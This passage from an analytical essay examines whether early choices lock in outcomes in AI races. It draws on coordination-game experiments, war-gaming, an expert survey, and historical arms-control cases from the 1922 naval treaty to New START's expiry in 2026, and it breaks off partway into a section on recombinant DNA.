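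The collapse of the large groups is an example of lock-in but not of path dependence, because every group ended at the lowest effort level wherever it had started. Crawford contrasts it with a game that the same experimenters ran in 1991, in which groups of nine earned money according to their median effort, so one person's low effort no longer set the result for everyone. These groups always settled on the median of their first round, which differed from group to group, even though a higher level would usually have paid everyone more.

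Whether first moves matter therefore depends on how many people it takes to spoil the result. A common format for reporting AI accidents is useful as long as most developers adopt it. This resembles the median game, and early adoption by a majority could keep the format in use for a long time. Preventing a catastrophe that any single developer could cause is closer to the game in which the lowest effort determines the result. In that game, a good start gives little protection if many developers take part.

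The experimenters also found a way to improve on a poor start. In 1993 they made 18 people bid for nine places in the median game before each round. All eight groups that did this reached the best outcome within five rounds, but none of the six groups that had played without an auction did. Paying a high price made sense only for someone who expected high effort from the others, so everyone who paid it could be more confident in the other players. Members of a safety agreement might gain similar confidence in one another if joining carried a burdensome condition, such as admitting inspectors.

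### The same payoffs after a different past

The best test of path dependence gives people the same game after different experiences. *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Romero, 2011) did this by changing the cost of effort, *c*. Hysteresis is a physics term for path dependence. Participants chose between high and low effort, and each earned the lowest effort in the group minus *c* times their own. For any *c* between 0 and 1, the game has an equilibrium in which everyone chooses high effort and another in which everyone chooses low effort.

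In some groups the cost started low and rose to 0.5, and in others it started high and fell to 0.5. Although all the groups then faced identical payoffs, those whose cost had risen chose high effort 85 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for those whose cost had fallen. Romero then cut the cost for the second set of groups and later restored it to 0.5, after which the share choosing high effort was 69 per cent. The temporary cut had moved most of them to the better equilibrium, and they stayed there after it ended.

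Jordi Brandts and David Cooper found much the same with bonuses in *A Change Would Do You Good* (2006). Four participants acted as employees of a firm. Each chose to work 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours, losing 5 points for every hour worked. Everyone received a bonus for each hour worked by the employee who worked least. With a bonus of 6 points, effort in most firms fell to little or nothing during the first ten rounds. Raising the bonus then increased effort, and cutting it later had little effect on firms whose employees had learned to work together.

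Large increases in the bonus worked no better than small ones, which is surprising because larger increases made long hours much less risky. An employee who works 40 hours instead of none gives up 200 points and gets back 40 times the bonus if the other three do the same. For this to be worthwhile, the employee needs to be 83 per cent sure that they all will at a bonus of 6, but only 36 per cent sure at a bonus of 14. Perhaps any visible change gave the employees a common signal to try again. If so, a government trying to interrupt a race might need to worry less about the size of an incentive than about whether every developer notices it at the same time.

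Temporary incentives do not always have lasting effects. After effort collapsed in their large groups, Van Huyck and colleagues made it free for five rounds, and most students then chose 7. As soon as effort became costly again, the lowest choice in every group returned to 1. Group size is the most likely reason this result differs from that of Brandts and Cooper, whose firms had only four employees, although the games also differed in other ways.

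Another remedy is to start small. Roberto Weber reported in 2006 that groups of 12 never achieved high effort when all 12 started together, but some did when they began with a few people and grew slowly. This worked only if newcomers knew how the group had behaved in earlier rounds. His result supports starting an AI agreement with a few leading developers and admitting others later, provided that the existing members have a good record of keeping to it.

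### Luck in repeated dilemmas

All of these games reward people for matching each other's effort. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette, 2018) reviews experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where the temptation to defect is stronger. Participants usually play with one partner until a random draw ends the match, then start again with someone else.

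Cooperation was rare when the matches were too short for it to be an equilibrium, and people did not reliably cooperate even when it was one. Cooperation depended on how confident people needed to be that their partner would cooperate too, and it was more common in games that required less confidence. In the earlier grim trigger calculation, the required confidence was one in seven or one in two. Fernández Domingos and Han add that the review found that people's attitudes to risk only weakly predicted their strategies, as in their own race experiment.

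Friederike Mengel, Ludovica Orlandi and Simon Weidenholzer used the review's data to look for path dependence in *Match length realization and cooperation in indefinitely repeated games* (2022). A random draw ends each match, so some sessions begin with long matches and others with short ones, under the same rules. Participants whose early matches were long cooperated more in later matches with new partners. A long match gives cooperation time to become worthwhile, while a short one rewards whoever defects first. People seem to have applied what they learned early on to later matches, even though that lesson was partly a result of chance.

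This is the closest experimental counterpart to the Pólya urn, because chance decided how long the first match lasted, and that length affected how participants behaved afterwards. Most of them probably did not know it was affecting them.

### How many people can overturn a convention

A group that has settled on bad behaviour might still change if enough of its members insist on something else. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Damon Centola, Joshua Becker and colleagues tested how many members that takes. In ten online groups of about 20 to 30 people, members repeatedly met in pairs to name a face in a photograph, and earned money when they chose the same name. Once a group had agreed on a name, the experimenters added people they had instructed to always use the same alternative name.

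The group kept the old name unless these people made up about a quarter or more of its members. Near that threshold, one extra person could decide whether the group switched to the new name.

The share of AI developers needed to change the others' behaviour is unlikely to be a quarter. In the experiment, one name for a face was as good as another, so the majority lost nothing by switching once enough of their partners had. A developer that stops racing may lose customers or investors, and its rivals may welcome its withdrawal. The people pushing for the new name also never gave in, because the experimenters had told them not to, whereas a company's board can replace a cautious chief executive.

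In *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (2021), James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler studied groups whose members' preferences shifted gradually until most would have been better off under a different norm. Anyone who switched early paid a penalty for being out of step. Many groups kept the harmful norm, even when members chose the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. Most groups changed when the experimenters helped them see that everyone would gain from it. Developers who privately want to slow down might be in a similar position, each waiting because it cannot tell how many of the others agree.

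### What a game is called

Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross tested whether a game's name affects how people play it in *The Name of the Game* (2004). American students played the same prisoner's dilemma, which the experimenters called the Community Game for some and the Wall Street Game for others. About two-thirds cooperated under the first name and about one-third under the second. Dormitory advisers had picked out the students they thought most and least likely to cooperate, but the two groups cooperated at similar rates.

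Tore Ellingsen, Magnus Johannesson and colleagues found the effect again in *Social framing effects* (2012), using the names Community Game and Stock Market Game. But the name made no difference when one player moved first and the other saw the move before responding, or when only one of the two players had a choice. If the name made people kinder, it should have mattered in those versions too, so Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that it changes what players expect from each other.

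This supports one step in the argument that talk of a race can cause one, because it shows that words alone can change expectations enough to change behaviour. If labels matter mainly when people have to guess what the other side is doing, letting governments observe each other's training runs should reduce the effect of speeches about a race.

Labels may also have influenced the AI race experiment. Its instructions described the game to every participant as a race for supremacy, so the results don't show how the same people would have behaved if it had been described as developing a technology together. Researchers could test this cheaply by running the game under both descriptions.

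### From volunteers to companies and governments

These participants played for little money. The bonus in the AI race experiment could not exceed £5, and a student in van Huyck and colleagues' game risked about a dollar a round. Larger stakes could make people more careful or increase the temptation to defect, and experiments with such small stakes cannot show which effect is stronger when the prize is a market or military superiority.

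The players were also individuals, whereas companies and governments decide in groups. Tim Wildschut, Brad Pinter and colleagues reviewed experiments on this difference in *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003) and found that groups playing prisoner's dilemmas against each other are generally more competitive than individuals. This is a reason to expect organisations to race more than the volunteers did.

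For *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* (2014), Brad LeVeck, Alex Hughes and colleagues had 102 policy and business leaders play a bargaining game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The leaders were more likely than students to reject low offers, although doing so cost them money. A side could likewise reject an AI agreement it thinks unfair, even if the agreement would leave it slightly better off than having none.

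Other differences make the experiments too pessimistic. Van Huyck and colleagues did not let their students talk, while diplomats and executives can explain their intentions for months. Experimenters also fix the payoffs, but a government can change them by passing a law. The experiments establish that path dependence happens among real people under known conditions, and that small groups can escape a bad equilibrium more easily than large ones. We cannot infer from them how strong either effect is between the United States and China.

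### Playing at being a government

Role-play is more realistic than experiments but less controlled. In the Intelligence Rising exercises, teams act as the governments of the United States and China and as leading AI companies, and decide over several turns what to research, what to deploy and whom to negotiate with. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described 43 of these games, played over four years, in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2025).

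Some patterns recurred across the games. Races between the teams were destabilising, and avoiding a catastrophe usually depended on international cooperation. Teams reached international agreements but often struggled to keep them. Companies' interests diverged from those of their governments. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, because a lead is worth less if a rival can steal the technology. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game.

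The agreements are the most useful of these observations. People who took on the roles and incentives of rivals still managed to agree, so those incentives did not force a race in every game. The crises fit the idea of a critical juncture.

But the evidence consists of what facilitators noticed and remembered. They also designed the game, including which technologies lead to which others and how dangerous they are, so a finding that races end badly may partly reflect the rules. Many participants come because they are already interested in AI risk, and signing a treaty in the game carries no real political or financial risk. The facilitators also did not set out to compare games with different early histories. They could do so by starting many games from the same scenario and randomly giving half of them a small agreement on the first turn.

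### What experts expect

Expert surveys can show whether specialists think the danger from racing is fixed, but not whether early behaviour persists. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The experts assessed 24 risks over five years, including "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states rush to deploy AI for advantage and release unsafe systems as a result.

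The panel gave the risk from competition an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest of the 24 risks. They estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments carried on as usual. The estimate fell to about 7 per cent if they made practical and affordable efforts to reduce the risks. This was one of the largest reductions for any of the risks, so the panel evidently did not think that competition must lead to disaster.

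The size of the reduction is less informative than it seems because Saeri and colleagues did not specify what the efforts were. One expert may have imagined a reporting rule and another an international treaty. They also point out that risks with high initial estimates had more room to fall.

The estimates may be too high. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and people who specialise in a danger tend to worry about it. In earlier forecasting studies, specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records. About 79 per cent of the panel came from Europe or North America, which is a particular weakness on a question that depends so much on China.

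The panel is also not independent of the other evidence. Its published members include The Anh Han, who helped design the AI race experiment and the evolutionary model of careless developers, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has long warned about the language of a race. Their judgement is well informed, but warnings from experts like them that competition is dangerous do not separately confirm their own research.

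The written comments are in some ways more informative than the numbers because they give reasons. One expert expected companies to release models they knew were harmful, as car and chemical manufacturers had done. Another thought the industry could quite easily make the race less intense, since no developer wants an accident that turns the public against all of them. Developers could set up a jointly owned insurance company, which would have a reason to check each member's safety. "It only requires a little bit of coordination," this expert wrote, but was less certain about coordination between countries.

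## Weapons technologies: when rivals limited themselves and when they did not

Rival governments agreed to limit battleships in 1922, and nuclear missiles and biological weapons in 1972, but failed to bring the atomic bomb under international control in 1946. A case supports path dependence if governments had more than one realistic option, a particular decision or event settled which one they took, and the choice was hard to undo. It counts against path dependence if the weapon's cost, its military usefulness or the balance of power would have led to the same result anyway.

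### Battleships between the wars

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were heading for a race in capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers at the core of a fleet. Congress had voted in 1916 to build a navy to rival Britain's, and Japan was planning a fleet of sixteen modern capital ships. But all three had reasons to stop. Britain was in debt, Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships it had approved, and Japan spent about a third of its national budget on its navy in 1921.

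In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by listing more than 60 ships that the American, British and Japanese navies should scrap. Within three months, the three countries signed a treaty with France and Italy. It limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan to 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3, with lower limits for France and Italy. With a few exceptions, the five countries agreed not to start building another capital ship for ten years.

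Cost explains why the three governments wanted a limit, but not the exact terms. Japan asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage. American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew that its delegates had permission to settle for 60, so Hughes held out for 60. Japan accepted this in return for a promise that the United States and Britain would not build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Without the codebreakers, the conference might have agreed on a different ratio or failed to agree.

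The treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed them, because a battleship takes years to build and foreign attachés could watch the shipyards. It worked less well for smaller ships, because it limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit how many a navy could build. Navies were soon building cruisers close to the maximum size, and a conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to limit cruiser numbers. American shipbuilders had paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to work against an agreement there, which the public learned two years later when he sued them for more money. In 1930 the three largest navies agreed to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well.

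The treaty also influenced which weapons came next by letting navies convert some unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Many Japanese officers found the ratio humiliating, and after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 they gained control of naval policy. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty. In January 1936 it walked out of talks in London because the other powers refused it equality, and the limits lapsed at the end of that year. Japan's changed ambitions explain the collapse better than any flaw in the treaty's text. But some effects of restraint outlasted the treaty. British shipyards and armour makers had closed for lack of orders, so Britain could not rearm as quickly as it wanted.

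### The Baruch Plan

In 1944, before anyone had built an atomic bomb, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and then Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on controlling the weapon. Both refused. That September, two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) compares at least seven proposals, of which these were the first.

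The most detailed proposal for international control of atomic energy came in March 1946 from a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, whose consultants included Oppenheimer. The committee thought inspectors alone could not stop countries from diverting uranium to weapons, so it wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The authority would spread these plants among several countries, so that no country would fall far behind the others if the scheme broke down. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

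President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present a plan to the United Nations. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," Baruch told the delegates on 14 June (Williams, 2005). He had changed the committee's plan so that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment, which might include atomic attack. His version would also begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States kept its bombs until later. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, its knowledge of its own uranium and of its own scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking it to reveal both before he decided whether to keep negotiating.

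Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would destroy all their atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, punish violations under their own laws, and keep the veto. Each plan required the other side to give up its advantage first. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which the others understood as a veto.

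A less one-sided plan was available, and Truman soon regretted appointing Baruch. But Zaidi and Dafoe think even a better plan would probably have failed, because Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Many American officials also saw the bomb as a substitute for a large army in Europe and expected their monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile.

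Any design would have faced one of these obstacles, because inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have revealed Soviet weaknesses to a country that already had the bomb. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this trade-off between transparency and security is a major reason arms control is so rare. Zaidi and Dafoe could imagine success only in very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, equal atomic and conventional strength on both sides, or leaders who worried far more about an arms race.

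Their conclusion is a judgement about a single case, and historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. It applies best to 1945 and 1946, but Bohr had wanted talks earlier, while the two countries were still allies and neither had a bomb. Nobody can say how Stalin would have replied. Soviet spies had already reported the project, so telling him about it might have earned little trust.

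Nuclear weapons became harder to control with every year of production. The world had fewer than 20 in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. In 1946 an international authority would have had to account for a small number of mines and plants, but by 1959 no inspector could have been sure of finding every hidden bomb. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the first Soviet test, in August 1949, effectively ended the chance to create a central authority. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was much weaker than the authority Acheson and Lilienthal had wanted.

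### Limits after the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over missiles in Cuba. Within a year they had set up a hotline between their capitals and, with Britain, signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958. They disagreed mainly about the inspections needed to tell underground tests from earthquakes. The United States wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. In July 1963 the negotiators left underground tests out and finished the treaty in less than two weeks.

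The crisis looks like a critical juncture, since both leaders became more willing to compromise after it. But public fear of radioactive fallout could also explain the treaty. So could the fact that both countries had just completed large series of tests and lost little by moving underground. Countries carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

In March 1963 Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with "15 or 20 or 25" nuclear powers. There are nine today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed the five countries that had already tested a bomb to keep their weapons, in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. Every other member gave up the right to build them and accepted inspections of its civilian nuclear plants. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

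The treaty probably reinforced itself, because each country that stayed without a bomb gave its neighbours one less reason to build one. American protection also reduced Germany's and Japan's need for a bomb, and American pressure helped to end secret programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Kennedy's estimate may also have been too high from the start, because many countries that could build a bomb did not want one. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

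In 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to restrict defences against missiles and to freeze the number of long-range missile launchers. Each country could by then destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so additional launchers were of little use. Each could also count the other's launchers from satellites, and both promised not to interfere with this monitoring.

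The freeze did not cover the number of warheads on each missile, and the timing of efforts to limit that number mattered a great deal. In 1968, five years before the Soviet Union, the United States began testing a missile that could send several warheads to separate targets. During those five years, a ban on test flights would have been fairly easy to check. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 to urge a suspension, but the first of the missiles entered service that June. Each side then proposed a ban that the other was almost certain to reject. The American proposal required inspections on Soviet soil, and the Soviet proposal allowed the test flights that the Soviet Union still needed.

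Once both countries had missiles with multiple warheads, satellites could count the silos but not the warheads inside them. Henry Kissinger, who had overseen the negotiations for Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully. A 1993 treaty would have removed multiple warheads from land-based missiles, but it never took effect. This case is stronger evidence of path dependence than the Baruch Plan, because the option of a ban existed, disappeared within a few years and proved very difficult to recover. Even so, the Soviet Union might have refused any ban that left it without a technology the Americans had already mastered.

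### Why nobody has used the bomb again

Schelling traced the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 to a tradition that leaders built up almost by accident. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald went further and argued that American leaders came to regard using the bomb as wrong. She compared their decisions about Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. In her view, fear of retaliation could not explain their restraint, because North Vietnam and Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and neither did the Soviet Union before 1949.

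People who credit deterrence reply that the Soviet Union or China might have retaliated on behalf of an ally. The weapons may also have been less useful than they sound. Colin Powell, the most senior American officer in 1991, had his staff study a nuclear attack on Iraqi troops. They found that seriously damaging one armoured division in the desert would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons.

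Surveys suggest that the public objects to nuclear use less strongly than Tannenwald's account of the leaders would imply. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported in 2013 that Americans became much more willing to choose a nuclear strike on a terrorist laboratory when they read that a conventional strike was less likely to destroy it. Deterrence and the norm against nuclear use predict the same behaviour in most crises. To separate their effects, historians need cases in which the bomb would have been useful and the target could not retaliate, directly or through an ally, and there have been very few.

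States may also have a self-interested reason to protect the norm. In 1967, scientists advising the Pentagon opposed nuclear attacks in Vietnam partly because others might follow the American example, and large American bases would be much better targets for a small nuclear weapon than guerrillas in a forest.

### The end of New START

New START, a treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped each country at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and had not resumed when the treaty expired. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. *The Aftermath*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), cites an American report that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the limits for another year, without verification, and Trump told a reporter that this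 "sounds like a good idea to me".

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American response to the offer (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). This left the two countries without binding limits on their long-range nuclear forces for the first time since the early 1970s (*After New START*, 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. By late September the six months had passed, and a Kremlin spokesman complained that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

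On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no talks on limits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They also repeated the 1985 statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". According to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*, the original statement helped make the arms reductions of 1987 and 1991 possible. The old wording gave the three rivals something they could all sign, but they have not yet agreed to limit any weapons.

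The balance of power explains much of the difficulty. RFE/RL reported that American officials said the treaty's end reflected reality because the United States faced threats from more than one rival. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control On Agenda* that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. China wants the other two to make large cuts before it accepts any limit. Two countries can agree on equal numbers, but three may find that no numbers satisfy them all. If each insisted on at least as many weapons as the other two combined, all three demands could be met only if no country had any weapons.

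China had about an eighth as many warheads as either Russia or the United States, so its arsenal does not fully explain why Washington left unanswered Russia's offer to keep the old limits for a year. Keeping them would have given negotiators a starting point. Negotiators now have to restore the limits and the inspections together, which the Kremlin expects to take a long time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* warned that both Russia and the United States seemed ready to deploy more weapons, though it is too early to say how many.

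### Germs as weapons

In November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. His military chiefs had wanted to keep the ability to retaliate in kind. The weapons acted slowly and depended on the weather, and the United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. But American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that germs sprayed from an aircraft could infect people across a very large area. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, saw this potential as a reason to stop. He argued that an American programme would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction, and that the United States had more to lose than they did if such weapons spread.

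The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, and almost every country has since joined. By 1973 the United States had destroyed its stocks and handed part of its main weapons laboratory to cancer researchers, which made its decision harder to reverse. But the convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

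The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. It created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted to the programme in 1992.

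Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. The American decision to give up biological weapons was sincere, but without inspections nobody in Moscow could tell it from a trick. This is a serious problem for the idea that one country can start a series of cooperative steps by setting an example, because giving up a weapon will not reassure a rival that already expects deception and cannot check.

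Adding the inspections that the convention lacked also proved difficult. Governments spent more than six years negotiating inspection rules, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said that inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would endanger the secrets of drug companies and of their own defensive research. Most members appear to have complied with the convention anyway, though many would have forgone biological weapons without it because the weapons had little military use.

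### Which limits lasted

| Limit | Main parties | Could rivals check it? | Value of what they gave up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | Three | Yes, by watching shipyards | High, but very expensive | Lapsed in 1936 |
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Two | Only with intrusive inspections | Very high | No agreement |
| Nuclear tests above ground, 1963 | Three | Yes, from a distance | Moderate, as they could test underground | Still in force |
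| Missile launchers, 1972 | Two | Yes, by satellite | Low, as both had enough | Replaced by later limits, the last of which lapsed in 2026 |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Many | No | Low for most countries | Still in force, with one enormous breach |

Verification helps, but it does not seem decisive in these cases. The limit on battleships collapsed when Japan wanted more, even though everyone could count them, while most countries seem to have obeyed the ban on biological weapons, which nobody could check. Perceived usefulness fits the results better, since governments rarely gave up anything they thought they would need. But governments can change their minds about what they need, as Japan did, and verification then gives the others time to respond.

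Bargaining is easier with few parties, as long as no outsider can upset the bargain. The limits on American and Russian missiles became harder to defend as a third country's arsenal grew. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted with about 190 members, but most of them had no nuclear weapons to give up.

Limiting a weapon early avoids having to persuade governments to give up something they already have. Before either had deployed nuclear weapons in orbit, the United States and the Soviet Union promised in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 not to place any there. The chance to set an early limit can pass quickly, as it did with the multiple-warhead missile. But early bans may succeed partly because governments have no strong wish to build the weapons in question. With so few cases and at least four factors, nobody can work out how much each factor contributed.

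### How far the comparison with AI holds

People who want international control of AI often cite these precedents. ControlAI, which campaigns for such control, argues in *Cold War to Code War* that the 1972 limits prepared the way for deeper cuts without achieving them. Others have proposed an "IAEA for AI", an idea that Vaynman and Tristan Volpe call "fundamentally flawed" in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). In June 2025 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn likewise published an article titled *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*.

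Almost any technology with military value also has civilian uses, and Vaynman and Volpe accept that governments have regulated nuclear and chemical technology despite this. They think AI is different because outsiders cannot easily tell military AI from civilian AI, and both are becoming part of almost everything that armies and companies do. They call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the rest of a country's military or economy, but an inspector checking what a general-purpose AI model is for might need to see its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it.

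Katzke and Futerman reached the opposite conclusion about superintelligence. They argued that a project to build it would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy, so other states could verify that nobody was running one. The two claims conflict less than they seem to because they concern different limits. A ban on military AI would fall into the dead zone, since the same model might schedule deliveries or air raids. A limit on the largest training runs would cover both military and civilian projects, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart.

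But Katzke and Futerman's description does not fit current practice. Companies train frontier models with the same methods and in the same buildings as the products they sell. A government hiding a superintelligence project might not need to disguise it as anything else.

#### Visible buildings, invisible work

A site that trains frontier models needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and large cooling systems, so satellites can detect it much as they detected missile silos. But satellites cannot show whether those chips are training a new model, running an old one or forecasting the weather, so verifying their use is more like counting the warheads on a missile than counting launchers. Inspectors or monitoring devices on the chips could provide some of the missing information if governments and companies were willing to allow them.

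Limits on one quantity also tend to move competition to another. Navies that could not build battleships built cruisers, and governments that froze their launchers added warheads. If governments capped computing power, developers would have more reason to look for algorithms that achieve more with each chip. A cap that was safe when negotiators agreed on it might become too loose within a few years, so they would need a way to revise it without starting again.

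#### Private developers

Governments owned the early nuclear programmes, but companies develop most advanced AI and, as Zaidi and Dafoe note, are likely to keep doing so whatever governments decide. Shearer's work in Geneva and the American concern for drug companies' secrets in 2001 show how commercial interests can obstruct limits on weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is more encouraging. Its inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants, and industry associations helped governments design rules that protect trade secrets.

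That precedent shows that private ownership need not prevent inspections, but chemical companies earned very little from chemical weapons, whereas AI developers would be accepting limits on their main product. Vaynman and Volpe expect some companies to cooperate anyway, because members of an agreement could win government contracts and keep access to valuable markets.

#### Speed and the value of more

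Talks on the 1972 missile limits lasted two and a half years, long enough for the United States to deploy a weapon that undermined the limits. AI developers release new models every few months, so a negotiation of the same length could end with limits on systems no longer in use. Negotiators finished the test ban quickly once they had dropped the part that was hardest to verify, which suggests a partial solution. But they could draw on years of technical discussion, and governments would need to begin similar discussions about AI well before a crisis.

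Experts disagree about whether a slower pace would be safer. Sarah Kreps argues in the 2025 collection that the greatest danger is a long period in which governments are unsure what their rivals' AI can do, so faster and more open progress could make miscalculation less likely. Miles Brundage, by contrast, argues that competition is already leading companies to neglect safety, and that the consequences grow as the systems become more capable. The missile gap gives Kreps some support, although the arms race continued after satellites ended the uncertainty.

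Nuclear weapons also have diminishing returns that AI may lack, and this difference may matter more than speed. A country that can retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from more weapons, which helped make the 1972 limits acceptable. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. If there is none, a government that accepts a limit always gives up something valuable. However, if Katzke and Futerman are right that winning the race is dangerous too, a limit could become attractive before anyone reaches such a point.

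Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone what the atomic bomb could do before negotiations on controlling it began. AI has had no equivalent demonstration, and some of its worst risks are still theoretical. This makes agreement on controlling AI less likely, though the Baruch Plan failed even after the two cities had been destroyed.

#### Making military AI easier to recognise

Governments can sometimes change whether outsiders can recognise a weapon. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. Later they buried the missiles in hardened silos to protect them, but kept launching satellites from open pads with rockets designed to carry heavier loads. They did this for military and engineering reasons, and it happened to make missiles much easier to identify from above.

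Vaynman and Volpe propose deliberately doing something similar for AI. The leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and agree to give military systems separate hardware, distinctive safety features or marks that others could verify. This would be easiest before armed forces build commercial models into most of their weapons, but some missiles already use AI to choose their targets. The agreement would not restrict the development of more powerful civilian models, so it could make a war between AI-equipped armies less likely without slowing the race to superintelligence.

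## Civilian technologies: delay, restraint and what the collected cases prove

People who hold back a civilian technology usually give up profit, scientific credit or a medical treatment, whereas governments that limit weapons give up military strength. Biologists paused some genetic experiments in 1974, governments agreed in 1987 to cut the chemicals that destroy ozone, and since 2015 scientists have tried to stop anyone from creating genetically edited babies. Researchers have compiled long lists of technologies that people delayed or abandoned, partly to find out whether developers could do the same with AI.

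### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford was working with genes from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory feared that these genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg had not planned to put the genes into *E. coli*, but he stopped because he could not be certain that his staff were safe.

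Other laboratories continued. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where the genes functioned. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and the academy turned to Berg.

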